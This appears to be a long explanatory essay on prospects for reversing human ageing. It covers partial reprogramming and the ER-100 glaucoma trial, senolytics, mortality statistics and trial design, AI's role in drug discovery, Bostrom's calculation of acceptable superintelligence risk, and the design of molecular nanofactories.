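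Some whole animals hardly age. Hydra are freshwater relatives of jellyfish, less than an inch long. Schaible and colleagues (2015) followed 2,256 of them, some from groups more than 41 years old, and found that neither their death rate nor their fertility got worse with age. The jellyfish *Turritopsis dohrnii* returns to a juvenile form after reproducing. Among mammals, naked mole-rats can live for more than 30 years, about ten times as long as mice. Ruby and colleagues reported in 2018 that the animals' risk of dying stayed roughly flat through adult life. Bowhead whales can live for about two centuries. Tartiere and colleagues describe a study of giant tortoises that found unusual changes in genes related to six of the original nine hallmarks of ageing.

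None of these animals' methods would work unchanged in people. A hydra stays young by replacing nearly all its cells every few weeks, which it can do because it has only a simple nerve net and little memory to lose. Mole-rats and whales show that mammals can evolve to age slowly, but not that an old mammal can become young.

Paul Nelson and Joanna Masel made a more careful argument for impossibility in 2017. In their mathematical model, some of a body's cells become sluggish as mutations build up, while others begin to multiply selfishly. Competition between cells removes the sluggish ones but encourages cancer, while suppressing that competition holds cancer back but lets sluggish cells accumulate. The model may explain why bodies cannot stay young on their own, but its assumptions would no longer hold if a doctor added fresh cells from outside and killed the cancerous ones.

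### Partial reprogramming

In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka found that four proteins could turn an adult mouse cell into a stem cell able to form any tissue. The proteins, OCT4, SOX2, KLF4 and MYC (OSKM for short), are transcription factors, which bind to DNA and turn genes up or down. A cell that goes through the whole process becomes young again but is no longer specialised, so a heart made of such cells would not beat. Partial reprogramming switches the factors on for a short time, so that gene activity becomes more youthful but the cell stays the same type.

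The first evidence from living animals came in 2016, when Ocampo and colleagues at the Salk Institute in California switched on all four factors for two days a week in mice with a mutation that makes them age very early. This raised the animals' median lifespan from 18 weeks to 24, but did not show that the method works against normal ageing. In 2020 Sinclair's group left out MYC because of its links to cancer and delivered the other three factors, OSK, to the eyes of mice. According to Huxiu's *全球首例人体内细胞重编程抗衰老疗法开始临床试验，治疗青光眼* (2026), twice as many of the nerve cells that link eye to brain survived an injury, and five times as many nerve fibres grew back. The treatment also improved sight in old mice and in mice with glaucoma, which destroys the same nerve cells.

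Rejuvenate Bio, an American company, tested OSK throughout the bodies of normal 124-week-old mice. In its 2024 paper, untreated mice lived about nine more weeks and treated ones about 18.5. The treatment more than doubled the time they had left but lengthened their whole lives by only about 7 per cent.

The main danger is reprogramming cells too far. In 2013 a Spanish group kept the four factors active in mice, and the animals developed teratomas, tumours that contain a mixture of tissues. Other mice have died of liver and gut failure, apparently because too many cells in those organs stopped functioning. Leaving out MYC lowers the risk of cancer but does not remove it. Different types of cell also respond at different speeds, so a dose that rejuvenates muscle might be dangerous in the liver. Nobody has yet found the right doses for the hundreds of cell types that a whole-body treatment would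 have to cover.

### The ER-100 trial

Life Biosciences, a Boston company that Sinclair co-founded, is running the first human trial of partial reprogramming. The company announced in January that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared its treatment, ER-100, for testing (Life Biosciences, 2026), and it treated the first patient in June. ER-100 is for glaucoma and NAION, a sudden loss of sight that follows poor blood flow to the optic nerve. Existing glaucoma treatments lower the pressure in the eye, which slows the disease but does not restore lost vision.

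Doctors inject ER-100 once into one eye. A harmless virus carries the three OSK genes into the cells, and a second virus carries the gene for a protein that acts as their switch. The switch works only while the patient takes doxycycline, a common antibiotic. In the trial, patients take it daily for eight weeks, along with a steroid to keep the immune system from attacking the viruses, as Lishchuk (2026) explains in *Эпигенетическое восстановление нейронов сетчатки выполнили первым пациентам с глаукомой*.

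The company presented its first results in October 2026, from three people with glaucoma who all received the lowest dose. *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* (Park, 2026) reports that the treatment appeared safe, with no serious side effects in the first 56 days, and that two of the three had early signs of better vision. Both improved on a test that measures the dimmest light a person can see at many points across the field of view. They gained more than four decibels at 28 per cent or more of the points. A gain of four decibels means seeing a light about two and a half times dimmer.

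This is encouraging but weak evidence. Ifeng's *“返老还童”疗法首次用于人体！2名青光眼患者视野出现改善* (2026) notes that the trial has no control group and that results of this test vary with a patient's attention and practice. In eyes with glaucoma, single points can shift by several decibels between visits without any treatment. Life Biosciences has not released the patients' full vision maps, the average change or their eye-chart scores. The patients were taking doxycycline for most of the period, so nobody yet knows whether the improvement lasts once the genes are off.

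As of late 2026, the trial continues, and no results from NAION patients have appeared. Its safety board has recommended tripling the dose for the next glaucoma patients. The company plans to treat up to 18 people, six of them with NAION, and expects to finish the main part of the trial in 2027, with follow-up until 2032.

Critics think the company has moved too quickly. Huxiu reports a concern that the switch might leak, leaving the genes slightly active without the antibiotic and allowing tumours to form. It also quotes scientists who want peer-reviewed results from monkeys. The company has presented monkey data at a conference, and *Life Biosciences reports advances in nonhuman primate studies on partial epigenetic reprogramming* (Hutton, 2024) relays the company's statement that ER-100 improved vision after an injury similar to NAION. In Scientific American's *World-first*, the longevity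 researcher Matt Kaeberlein says "the potential for catastrophic side effects is high", but he considers the eye a sensible place to begin because mistakes there are less likely to kill.

Even a clear success would not show whether the treated cells are younger or just healthier, a question that Pete Williams, who studies the optic nerve, raises in the same article. Life Biosciences is also studying reprogramming in animals with liver disease, but says it is not yet trying to rejuvenate the whole body. *Dr. Sinclair, ER-100, SL-100, and Longevity for Bean* (Griffin, 2026) mentions a pill, SL-100, that may come later.

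### Clearing senescent cells

Killing harmful cells is simpler than rejuvenating them. A senescent cell has permanently stopped dividing but has not died. This protects a young body from cancer, because a damaged cell that cannot divide cannot form a tumour. Senescent cells also help wounds heal. But in old age they accumulate and release substances that inflame surrounding tissue. Drugs called senolytics kill them by blocking the signals that keep them alive.

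Baker and colleagues (2016) engineered mice so that a drug would destroy cells in which the gene p16 was highly active, a common sign of senescence. Treatment from the age of one year raised median lifespan by about a quarter. Two years later, Xu and colleagues treated ordinary mice aged two years or more with dasatinib, a leukaemia drug, and quercetin, a compound found in many plants. These mice lived 36 per cent longer from the start of treatment than untreated ones. The same team put senescent cells into young mice and found that roughly one such cell in 10,000 was enough to weaken them. Senescence therefore meets all three tests for a hallmark fairly well.

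Results in humans have been less impressive. López-Otín and colleagues list two small early trials of dasatinib and quercetin. Patients with scarred lungs performed better in physical tests, and patients with diabetic kidney disease had fewer senescent cells in their fat. In a larger trial in 2020, a senolytic from Unity Biotechnology did no better than a placebo against arthritis of the knee. In another larger trial, with 60 older women, Farr and colleagues reported in 2024 that dasatinib and quercetin did not significantly reduce the breakdown of bone. No regulator has approved a senolytic as a treatment for ageing.

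One problem is that some senescent cells are useful. When Grosse and colleagues (2020) removed p16-rich cells from mice, they destroyed cells that line blood vessels in the liver. The mice did not replace them, and scar tissue formed. A better drug would kill only the harmful senescent cells, but biologists do not yet have a reliable way to tell these from the useful ones. Even a perfect senolytic would not make the surviving cells any younger.

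### Drug combinations and old blood

Several existing drugs lengthen the lives of mice by weakening the signals that make cells grow. Rapamycin, which transplant patients take to prevent rejection, blocks a protein complex called mTORC1 that responds to food. Trametinib, a cancer drug, blocks a separate growth pathway called Ras–MEK–ERK. In 2025, Gkioni and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Biology of Ageing in Cologne reported the effects of giving mice one or both drugs from early adulthood. Trametinib alone lengthened their lives by 5 to 10 per cent, rapamycin alone by 15 to 20 per cent, and the two together by about 30 per cent. The mice given both drugs also had fewer liver tumours and less inflammation in the brain.

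The gains roughly added together, which suggests that the two drugs act on partly separate causes. If each treatment added its own benefit, combining several modest ones could have a large effect.

The mice took the drugs for most of their lives and still grew old, only later, so the drugs slowed ageing rather than reversing it. Rapamycin can also help when started late. In a 2009 American experiment, mice that first received it at about 20 months lived longer, though this may have been because it delayed their cancers. Both drugs have side effects that matter to a healthy person. Rapamycin can weaken immunity and raise blood sugar, and trametinib can damage the heart and eyes. In the PEARL trial, reported in 2025, healthy adults who took low doses of rapamycin for 48 weeks had no significant change in the fat around their organs, the trial's main measure. No published trial has tested rapamycin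 and trametinib together against ageing in people.

Experiments with blood come closer to reversal. When surgeons join the circulation of an old mouse to that of a young one, several of the old mouse's tissues become more youthful. Diluting an old mouse's blood with salt water and albumin, a common blood protein, has a similar effect, so part of the benefit must come from removing something harmful. Many scientists had at first looked for a rejuvenating substance in young blood. Tartiere and colleagues also say that a single transfusion of old blood produces signs of ageing in young mice. An old body's blood could therefore make a transplanted young organ age faster.

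### Replacing cells and organs

Surgeons can replace a failed kidney without knowing what ageing is or which of its hallmarks caused the failure. The main obstacles to replacing organs are supply and rejection. Companies are trying to solve both with organs from genetically modified pigs. In January 2025 surgeons in Boston gave a 66-year-old man, Tim Andrews, a kidney from a pig with 69 genetic edits. They removed it after 271 days, when it began to fail. Organs grown from a patient's own cells would avoid most rejection, but nobody can yet grow a full-sized human kidney or heart.

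Cells are easier to replace than organs. In 2025 a Chinese group led by Guang-Hui Liu reported injecting elderly macaques with human stem cells every two weeks for 44 weeks. The group had altered a gene called FOXO3 in the cells to make them resist senescence. Many of the monkeys' tissues became less inflamed, the animals did better on a memory test, and none developed tumours. Few of the injected cells seem to have settled permanently. The group attributes much of the benefit to tiny packages of molecules that the cells release, so the treatment was closer to giving a drug than to replacing cells.

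Even an unlimited supply of organs would not rejuvenate a person completely. Blood vessels, nerves, skin and connective tissue run through the whole body, and surgeons cannot replace them all. Major operations are also most dangerous for the old and frail, who would need the most of them.

### Repair by medical nanomachines

Robert Freitas, an American nanotechnology researcher, has proposed a method that would in principle deal with every kind of damage. Swarms of machines smaller than a cell would travel through the blood, enter cells one at a time and repair them. In his 2002 essay *Death Is an Outrage*, the machines first clear out the waste that cells cannot break down, then replace the chromosomes, and finally repair any remaining structures that the cell cannot mend, such as failed mitochondria.

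A 2007 paper describes the second stage in detail. A machine that Freitas calls a chromallocyte would crawl along the wall of a small blood vessel, push into the tissue and enter a chosen cell. It would then replace all the DNA in the nucleus with corrected copies of the patient's own chromosomes, made in a factory outside the body. Afterwards it would return to the blood, and doctors would filter it out. It could remove mutations, which none of the other treatments can do. It could also renew a neuron's contents while leaving its connections in place.

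Nobody has built a chromallocyte or any part of one, and the design assumes a mature form of molecular nanotechnology, whose feasibility is disputed. It also assumes a great deal of biological knowledge. The machine would need a description of a healthy version of each cell, and it would have to restore the epigenetic marks as well as the DNA, because without the right marks a liver cell would stop functioning as a liver cell.

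### What AI has contributed

The best-known AI result in this field is an improvement to Yamanaka's factors. With the natural proteins, fewer than 0.1 per cent of treated cells usually turn into stem cells, and the process can take three weeks. Retro Biosciences, a longevity company in California, asked OpenAI for help. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025) describes how the two companies redesigned two of the factors, SOX2 and KLF4, using GPT-4b micro, a small language model that OpenAI had trained mainly on protein sequences.

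SOX2 has 317 amino acids and KLF4 has 513, which allows around 10^1000 possible variants. Earlier researchers had usually changed a few amino acids at a time. The model's versions of SOX2 differed from the natural protein by more than 100 amino acids on average. Over 30 per cent of those that Retro tested worked better than the original, compared with the usual rate of fewer than 10 per cent in traditional screens. Close to half of the tested KLF4 versions also worked better than the original. The best combinations raised stem cell markers more than 50-fold. More than 30 per cent of cells from three donors over 50 began to show the markers within seven days.

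Retro also looked for signs of rejuvenation. Its scientists broke the DNA of human skin cells with a chemotherapy drug and then added either the natural or the redesigned factors. Cells with the redesigned factors had fewer breaks left. The difference was statistically significant, but not overwhelmingly so, with p-values between 0.01 and 0.04.

These results all came from cells in laboratory dishes, and most were measurements of full reprogramming, which a treatment must avoid. A stronger factor might allow a shorter and safer dose, or it might push cells past the safe point sooner. Only animal experiments can show which is true. OpenAI's account discloses that its chief executive, Sam Altman, has invested in Retro.

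AI has helped with other treatments too. In 2023 Wong and colleagues used a neural network to search more than 800,000 compounds for senolytics. They found three promising ones, one of which reduced signs of senescence in the kidneys of old mice. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target and design a drug, rentosertib, for a lung-scarring disease that mainly affects older people. In a 2025 trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost about 20. The drug has not been shown to affect ageing itself.

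General models for biology are newer. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports on GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI built to reason better about biochemistry and genomics. OpenAI puts the usual time from finding a drug target to approval in the United States at 10 to 15 years, and only one in ten drugs that enter human trials succeeds. A model that finds better targets could improve those odds considerably. It could also help design a gene switch that does not leak, or a virus that reaches only one type of cell. These are mostly design problems, which a superintelligence should be very good at solving. It would still need to learn from living animals how long each tissue can safely be reprogrammed.

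### The brain

No treatment has yet made an old mammal young again. The best treatments so far rejuvenate some tissues or modestly extend life, but none removes the mutations in a body's cells or softens all of its stiffened tissue. The brain is the hardest part, because a person would want to restore its health without losing what is stored in it.

Most neurons are as old as the person. Neuroscientists think memories depend largely on which neurons are connected and how strongly, so treatments that work inside existing cells are the safest for memory. López-Otín and colleagues list mouse experiments in which OSKM preserved the function of the hippocampus, a brain region essential for forming new memories. But nobody knows whether reprogramming that went slightly too far would also weaken old connections. A treated mouse may learn a new maze faster but forget an earlier one, so researchers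 would have to test both learning and recall. Reprogramming also can help only neurons that are still alive.

Surgeons can already replace some neurons. In a trial that Tabar and colleagues reported in 2025, 12 people with Parkinson's disease received dopamine-producing cells grown from stem cells, and the grafts survived without serious side effects from the cells. Such cells can help without reproducing an exact set of connections, because they mostly adjust activity across a wide area. But a replacement neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, would lack the connections that its predecessor had built up over decades.

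The biologist Jean Hébert has proposed replacing the cortex in small pieces over many years, so that neighbouring tissue could take over the work of each piece before it was removed. Some support comes from patients with slow-growing tumours in areas that handle speech, who can often still talk because other areas have taken over. But people practise speech every day, which gives the rest of the brain a chance to learn it. A childhood memory that they may never recall could disappear with the tissue that held it.

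The same problem is worse in Alzheimer's disease. New neurons might restore a patient's ability to learn and remember, but they could not restore memories that existed only in connections the disease had destroyed. A medical nanomachine could not restore those memories either, unless somebody had recorded the connections beforehand.

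## Proving that a treatment reverses ageing, and what it would do to lifespans

A treatment can sharpen eyesight or clear senescent cells without making the whole body younger. The death rate is a broader test, because it reflects every kind of decline that can kill. In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz found that it rises through adult life in a regular way, now known as Gompertz's law:

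hazard = a × e^(bx)

Here x is age, a sets the general level of risk, and b sets how fast the risk grows with age. The risk doubles every ln 2 ÷ b years. For American men in 2010–2019, *A unifying theory of aging and mortality* puts b at about 0.085, so the risk doubles every 8.2 years.

The law still fits well. In *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026), an American's yearly risk of death is about 0.2 per cent at 40, 1 per cent in the early sixties, 6 per cent in the early eighties and 19 per cent in the early nineties. Hardship seems to change *a* much more than *b*. *Deciphering death* (Kirkwood, 2015) describes a comparison of India in 1900, Mexico in 1940, Sweden in 1949 and the United States in three different years. Death rates in early life differed greatly, but after 40 the risk doubled about every eight years in all of them. Australians in Japanese prison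 camps in 1945 died at a much higher rate than civilians at home, yet their risk rose with age at about the same pace.

### Why halving the risk adds only eight years

If the risk of death doubles with every eight years of age, halving it at every age gives each person the risk of someone eight years younger. That would add only about eight years to the average life, and about six for a person who is already 70. Even a 90 per cent cut would add only about 27 years. Cancer causes roughly a fifth of American deaths, so a complete cure would add two or three years.

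Slowing the rise has a much larger effect. Halving b for the American men above would raise the most common age at death from about 86 to about 155.

These calculations assume that a and b can change independently, which may not be true. Gavrilova and Gavrilov (2019), in *Compensation Effect of Mortality*, analysed life tables for 241 countries and regions and found that where the initial risk of death is lower, it usually rises faster with age. The mortality curves meet at about age 95, so the usual improvements may do little for the very old. Gompertz noticed that the risk seemed to level off after 92, but *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors* attributes low recorded death rates at these ages to faulty data.

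Reversing ageing would lower a person's risk of death to that of someone younger. If a treatment made people in their early eighties as healthy as people in their early sixties, their yearly risk of death would fall from 6 per cent to 1 per cent and then start to climb again.

A treatment can lower the death rate without reversing ageing. Kirkwood describes an experiment in which Mair and colleagues switched fruit flies from one diet to another. The flies soon died at the same rate as flies that had always eaten the new diet, so their earlier diet had no lasting effect. *Hacking Aging* treats this as a temporary change in the risk of death, with little effect on ageing itself, and suggests that smoking works in a similar way. The best evidence of reversal would be a risk of death that falls to the level of younger people and continues to match theirs as both groups age, even after treatment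 stops.

### Where the 1,400 years come from

If the yearly risk of death stayed constant at h, the mean remaining life would be 1/h years, and half of all people would die within ln 2 ÷ h years. At a 20-year-old's risk of about 0.07 per cent, the mean is about 1,400 years and the median about 990. The mean is higher because one in twenty people would live more than 4,000 years. One in ten would die within the first 150 years.

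The result depends heavily on the age at which the risk stays fixed. The next table uses American death rates for 2024. Its median for age 20 is slightly below 990 because the exact risk is 0.0714 per cent.

| Risk fixed at the level of age | Yearly risk of death | Mean remaining life | Median remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.010% | 10,200 years | 7,100 years |
| 20 | 0.071% | 1,400 years | 970 years |
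| 30 | 0.127% | 790 years | 550 years |
| 40 | 0.219% | 460 years | 320 years |
| 50 | 0.390% | 260 years | 180 years |

Most 20-year-olds who die are killed by accidents, violence or suicide, so lifespans could exceed 1,400 years in a society with much safer cars and streets, even without further progress against ageing. But the 1,400-year figure also assumes that treatment leaves no slowly growing damage behind. *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan* models people who have escaped every cause of ageing except the mutations that build up in their cells. Their median lifespan is between 146 and 194 years. The model excludes transplants and any way to slow the mutations, so medicine might extend lives further. But it suggests that reprogramming cells, which leaves their mutations in place, would fall far short of 1,400 years unless doctors also replaced cells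 or repaired their DNA.

### Longevity escape velocity

People could live for centuries without a complete cure if each partial treatment kept them alive until the next one. *Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004) describes a point at which death rates fall so fast that people's remaining life expectancy grows as time passes. Researchers call this longevity escape velocity.

Under Gompertz's law, the risk of death rises by about 9 per cent with each year of age. To cancel that increase, the risk at any given age would have to fall by about 8 per cent a year. De Grey complained in 2004 that other writers had not considered what would happen if it fell by more than 2 per cent a year.

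Nothing like this is happening yet. American life expectancy rose by 0.6 years in 2024, to 79.0, and Arias and colleagues attribute much of the gain to fewer fatal injuries. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* reports that progress has slowed in much of Western Europe, though parts of Spain, Italy and Switzerland are still improving.

Escape velocity is also harder to sustain than to reach. A treatment that takes ten years off a person's biological age gives researchers about ten years to find the next one. The next treatment must repair the damage the first one left, which will probably be harder to treat.

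### How many deaths a trial needs

A trial that compares death rates depends on the number of deaths, not directly on the number of patients. If half the patients receive the treatment, the number of deaths required is roughly

d = 4(z₁ + z₂)² ÷ (ln HR)²

HR is the hazard ratio, the death rate of treated patients divided by that of untreated ones. The value of z₁ sets the risk of a false positive, usually 5 per cent (z₁ = 1.96), and z₂ sets the chance of detecting a real effect, usually 80 per cent (z₂ = 0.84).

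Researchers must observe about 630 deaths to show that a treatment cuts the death rate by 20 per cent (a hazard ratio of 0.8), but only about 65 to show that it halves the rate, because a larger effect is easier to distinguish from chance.

How long this takes depends on the patients' age. The next table assumes 10,000 people who all start on the same day, die at the average American rate if untreated, and benefit at once if treated.

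| Age at the start | Time to show a 20% cut | Time to show a halving |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Nearly 12 years | About 2 years |
| 70–74 | About 3 years | About 5 months |
| 80–84 | About 14 months | About 2 months |

Real trials would take longer, because volunteers are usually healthier than average and many treatments need time to work. Even so, researchers could show within a year or two that a powerful rejuvenation treatment works in very old people, without waiting for anyone to live to 150.

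A treatment that only stopped ageing would be much harder to confirm than one that reversed it, because reversal would lower patients' risk of death immediately. If ageing only stopped, treated and untreated patients would have the same risk on the first day. After a year the treated patients' risk would be only 8 per cent lower, and it would take eight years to be half that of the untreated patients.

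Short trials cannot detect harm that comes late. Suppose a gene therapy left a few cells slightly too active, and they formed tumours after ten years. A two-month trial could find a very large fall in deaths and miss the tumours. Adding patients would not shorten the wait. An 80-year-old might still reasonably accept a risk that a 30-year-old should not.

If the treatment worked, the low number of deaths would also make it hard to tell whether the risk of dying was constant or slowly rising. Among 10,000 treated people with a 20-year-old's risk of death, only about seven would die each year. Researchers might need to follow hundreds of thousands of people for a decade to be sure. Until then, an average lifespan of 1,400 years would be an extrapolation that assumes the risk stays constant.

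### Ageing clocks and what regulators accept

Researchers would like to tell whether a treatment works without waiting to see how long participants live. An ageing clock is a formula that estimates a person's biological age from measurements such as chemical marks on DNA or proteins in the blood. If a treatment reliably lowered this estimate, and such reductions reliably meant a longer life, a trial might need only a few hundred people and a few months.

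Ageing clocks predict death, some better than others. Marioni and colleagues found in 2015 that people whose DNA marks made them look five years older than they were had a 21 per cent higher risk of dying. Five calendar years raise the risk by about 54 per cent, so this clock captured only part of what ageing does. GrimAge, which Lu and colleagues published in 2019, does better because they trained it on people's times of death. Each extra year on GrimAge is associated with about a 10 per cent higher risk, close to the effect of a calendar year. *A review of the biomedical innovations for healthy longevity* describes a simpler measure, an index of 34 health problems and abilities, that predicts death much better than calendar age.

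But a clock that predicts death in untreated people may still mislead researchers about a treatment. Grey hair is a sign of age, but dyeing it does not lengthen life. Irregular heartbeats misled doctors in this way in the 1980s. Heart patients who had them were more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed them. When a large American trial compared two of the drugs with a placebo, 63 patients on the drugs died and 26 on the placebo.

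Different clocks can also give different results for the same treatment. In a two-year trial of eating less, Waziry and colleagues (2023) found that the pace of ageing slowed by 2 to 3 per cent on one clock, while GrimAge and another clock showed no significant change. Other researchers have found that biological age rises after major surgery and falls during recovery, so a lower reading may only mean that a patient is less ill. *Replacement-Based Ageing Interventions for Systemic Rejuvenation* describes a trial in which replacing people's blood plasma lowered their measured biological age, but reports that researchers still need to identify the most informative clocks for such treatments.

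A surrogate endpoint is regulators' term for a measurement that stands in for the real benefit. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts lower blood pressure, for example, because many trials have shown that lowering it prevents strokes. In 2025, its list of accepted surrogates contained no ageing clock. Developers still seek approval for particular diseases, as Life Biosciences is doing with ER-100.

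The proposed TAME trial would test a broader claim by giving the diabetes drug metformin to about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 and counting deaths and new cases of several age-related diseases. The FDA was receptive to the design in 2015, but the organisers have struggled to raise the money. The agency's veterinary branch has gone further, accepting in 2025 that LOY-002, a pill for older dogs, could reasonably be expected to lengthen their lives.

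The first treatment that greatly reduced human deaths would make later ones easier to test. Researchers could check which ageing clocks had changed in the patients who went on to live longer, and regulators would then have a reason to trust those clocks. A superintelligence could design better clocks from existing data, but it could not validate them without treated patients.

### Whether superintelligence could hurry the proof

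*Artificial Superintelligence is not going to magically cure all diseases*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even a superintelligence would take a long time to defeat ageing, because data is scarce and feedback is slow. AI companies trained their models on billions of examples of text and images, but no comparable collection describes the chemistry of human bodies at every age. People can judge a picture in seconds, while a drug's side effects may take decades to appear. The post concludes that "there's no way to rush animal and human clinical trials". It argues for spending the money now going into superintelligence directly on ageing research, which it estimates would increase that field's funding at least a hundredfold.

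One critic replied that a superintelligence could produce its own data by running trillions of tiny experiments on human tissue. The critic added that it could also test treatments on short-lived animals, such as zebrafish bred to develop cancer within weeks, or on bodies donated to science, and that it might even simulate biology from the atoms up. The post's author answered that nobody knows how to simulate processes ranging from single molecules to whole bodies, and that the first nanomachines in living patients would probably kill many of them. The critic also granted that governments or patients might refuse a cure.

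The post is right that late side effects take years to appear and that old data on untreated people can't reveal them. But it is wrong to treat every trial as equally slow, because a trial could show within months that a treatment halved deaths among people in their eighties. Trials in mice can also be faster, since a mouse's risk of death doubles in 220 days, about 14 times as fast as a human's, according to an estimate Kirkwood cites. But mice are useful only for testing treatments that work the same way in people, and many do not.

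Amodei's timetable, which would fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten, looks possible for a first treatment with a clear effect on old people. He also suggests that this progress could double the human lifespan to about 150 years. Researchers could not confirm such a lifespan within a decade. At best, they could show that treated people in their eighties had the death rates of much younger adults, and continue to follow them.

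### Bostrom's 97 per cent

In his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom uses the 1,400 years to argue for accepting danger. About 170,000 people die every day, and most people alive today will die within decades. He therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

The basic calculation assumes that the average person now has 40 years left, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence went well. Let x be the chance that it kills everyone at once. Launching it raises life expectancy if

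(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever x is below about 97 per cent. If success would add only 20 years, making 60 in all, the limit falls to a third. Bostrom also allows for a better life afterwards. If each year were twice as good as a year now, the limit in the 20-year case would rise to two thirds.

The 1,400-year figure matters less than it seems to, because 400 years would already give a limit of 90 per cent. In reply to a reader, Bostrom said he had chosen 1,400 "somewhat arbitrarily" to illustrate the point. If mutations held the median lifespan to between 146 and 194 years, the limit for a person in their early thirties would be roughly 65 to 75 per cent. If slow trials made people wait ten years after the launch for rejuvenation, and they kept dying at the present rate meanwhile, the limit would drop only from 97 to 96 per cent.

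How much people care about the distant future matters far more. Bostrom's later models value a year of life 3 per cent less for every year it is delayed, so a year of life 23 years from now counts half as much as one today. The next table applies his formulas to several outcomes.

| Remaining life expectancy if it goes well | Highest worthwhile risk, all years equal | Highest worthwhile risk, 3% discount |
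|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 15% |
| 150 years | 73% | 33% |
| 400 years | 90% | 41% |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 44% |
| Unlimited | Anything below 100% | 45% |

With the discount, even an endless life would not justify a risk of more than 45 per cent, unless life also became better.

These limits compare launching now with never launching. People could also wait while researchers made the technology safer. If the risk is 20 per cent and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year, a year's delay would lower the risk to 18 per cent, but about 2.5 per cent of people would die of ordinary causes in the meantime. The two effects nearly cancel, and the best delay in Bostrom's model is about eight months. At a starting risk of 50 per cent, it is more than nine years. He suggests developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before using it fully, when researchers can test the actual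 system. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and that he is not calling the 97 per cent risk acceptable.

### Objections to the calculation

The most common objection to Bostrom's paper is that it counts only people alive today. Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, which Bostrom's earlier work treated as the main reason to avoid it. Discussing the paper on the forum LessWrong, Oliver Habryka called indifference to this loss "deeply sociopathic". Bostrom replied that counting only living people is not his overall view, but that it may be part of a sensible one and is worth working out separately. He added that governments spend much more on living citizens than on future ones.

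The best delay is considerably longer if people care even a little about the future. One reader reran the model assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. With a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay rose from eight months to 11 years, and people could still expect to live about 1,000 years. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, had earlier found that humanity could rationally accept risks of a few per cent, and that selfish decision-makers should accept higher ones.

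In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that nobody has asked the people who would bear the risk. He thinks most people would flatly refuse 1,000 years of life if it came with even a small chance that everyone dies, and he wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Jan Kulveit, another critic on LessWrong, points out that people also want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as the survival of the world and of their children. These objections are a serious problem for the 97 per cent figure, because it describes a gamble that hardly anyone would take. Bostrom allows for some of this caution by giving extra years less weight when a life is already long, which makes the best delay longer in many cases.

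The calculation also averages life expectancy across everyone. If only 3,000 billionaires received the treatment, the average would rise by a few hours, and almost no risk would be worth taking. If one person in ten received it, a risk of up to about 77 per cent would be worth taking, but the other nine would be risking their lives for somebody else's benefit. Other readers raised outcomes worse than death that the paper leaves out, such as permanent rule by whoever controls the AI.

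The figure of 40 years is the weakest assumption for anyone who expects medicine to advance without superintelligence. If weaker AI systems could help scientists reverse ageing, people could have most of the benefit without the risk of superintelligence. If such treatments gave people 700 years, the limit would fall from 97 to 50 per cent, and far fewer people would die while waiting for better safety. Bostrom accepts this, writing that it might make sense to delay superintelligence for 50 years if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years. Critics object that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. He answers that progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far, though AI might speed it up before superintelligence arrives.

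## How molecular nanotechnology would work, and whether physics allows it

Freitas's cell-repairing machines and much of Bostrom's 2003 list depend on molecular nanotechnology, which means manufacturing things atom by atom. In a 1959 talk, the physicist Richard Feynman imagined factories that build smaller factories, down to machines that arrange atoms. Drexler's popular book *Engines of Creation* made the idea famous. He worked out much of the physics in his 1991 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation*, and expanded it into a textbook, *Nanosystems* (1992), which is the best-known technical case for the technology.

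According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015), *Engines of Creation* tried to estimate the outer limit of what future machines could make, while *Nanosystems* argued more cautiously for a smaller range of machines and materials. An objection to the first book may therefore not apply to the second.

### From molecules to finished goods

Chemists normally mix substances in a liquid and let the molecules collide at random. Each molecule meets many places where it could react, so chemists have to find molecules that react mainly at the right one. In mechanosynthesis, a machine would carry a reactive fragment to one site on the object under construction and hold it there. Because the fragment would touch only that site, it could be reactive enough to bond to almost anything.

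*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) shows one of Drexler's proposed reactions. A tool presses a carbon fragment against a strained double bond on the object being built, and the fragment attaches. The tool still holds the fragment by another double bond. The tool twists a quarter turn, which breaks half of that bond, then pulls away, which breaks the other half and leaves the carbon behind.

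A nanofactory would repeat steps like these on an enormous scale. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe the design in *Nanosystems*, which works roughly as follows:

1. Small organic molecules enter in a liquid. Pockets that fit only one kind of molecule pick out the right ones and pass them inside.
2. Machinery turns the molecules into reactive fragments and attaches them to tools.
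3. "Mills" carry the tools past the growing parts on conveyor belts. Each mill repeats the same few reactions, and together they build blocks between 0.1 and 1 micrometre across.
4. Programmable arms join the blocks into larger parts.
5. Bigger and slower arms join those parts into still larger ones, until the last stage assembles the product.

The full design has ten stages and would make a one-kilogram object, about 20 centimetres across, in around an hour. Drexler calls this convergent assembly. In his example, if robots built a car from a thousand pieces, smaller robots built each piece from a thousand smaller ones, and so on, only ten levels of assembly would separate the car from its molecules.

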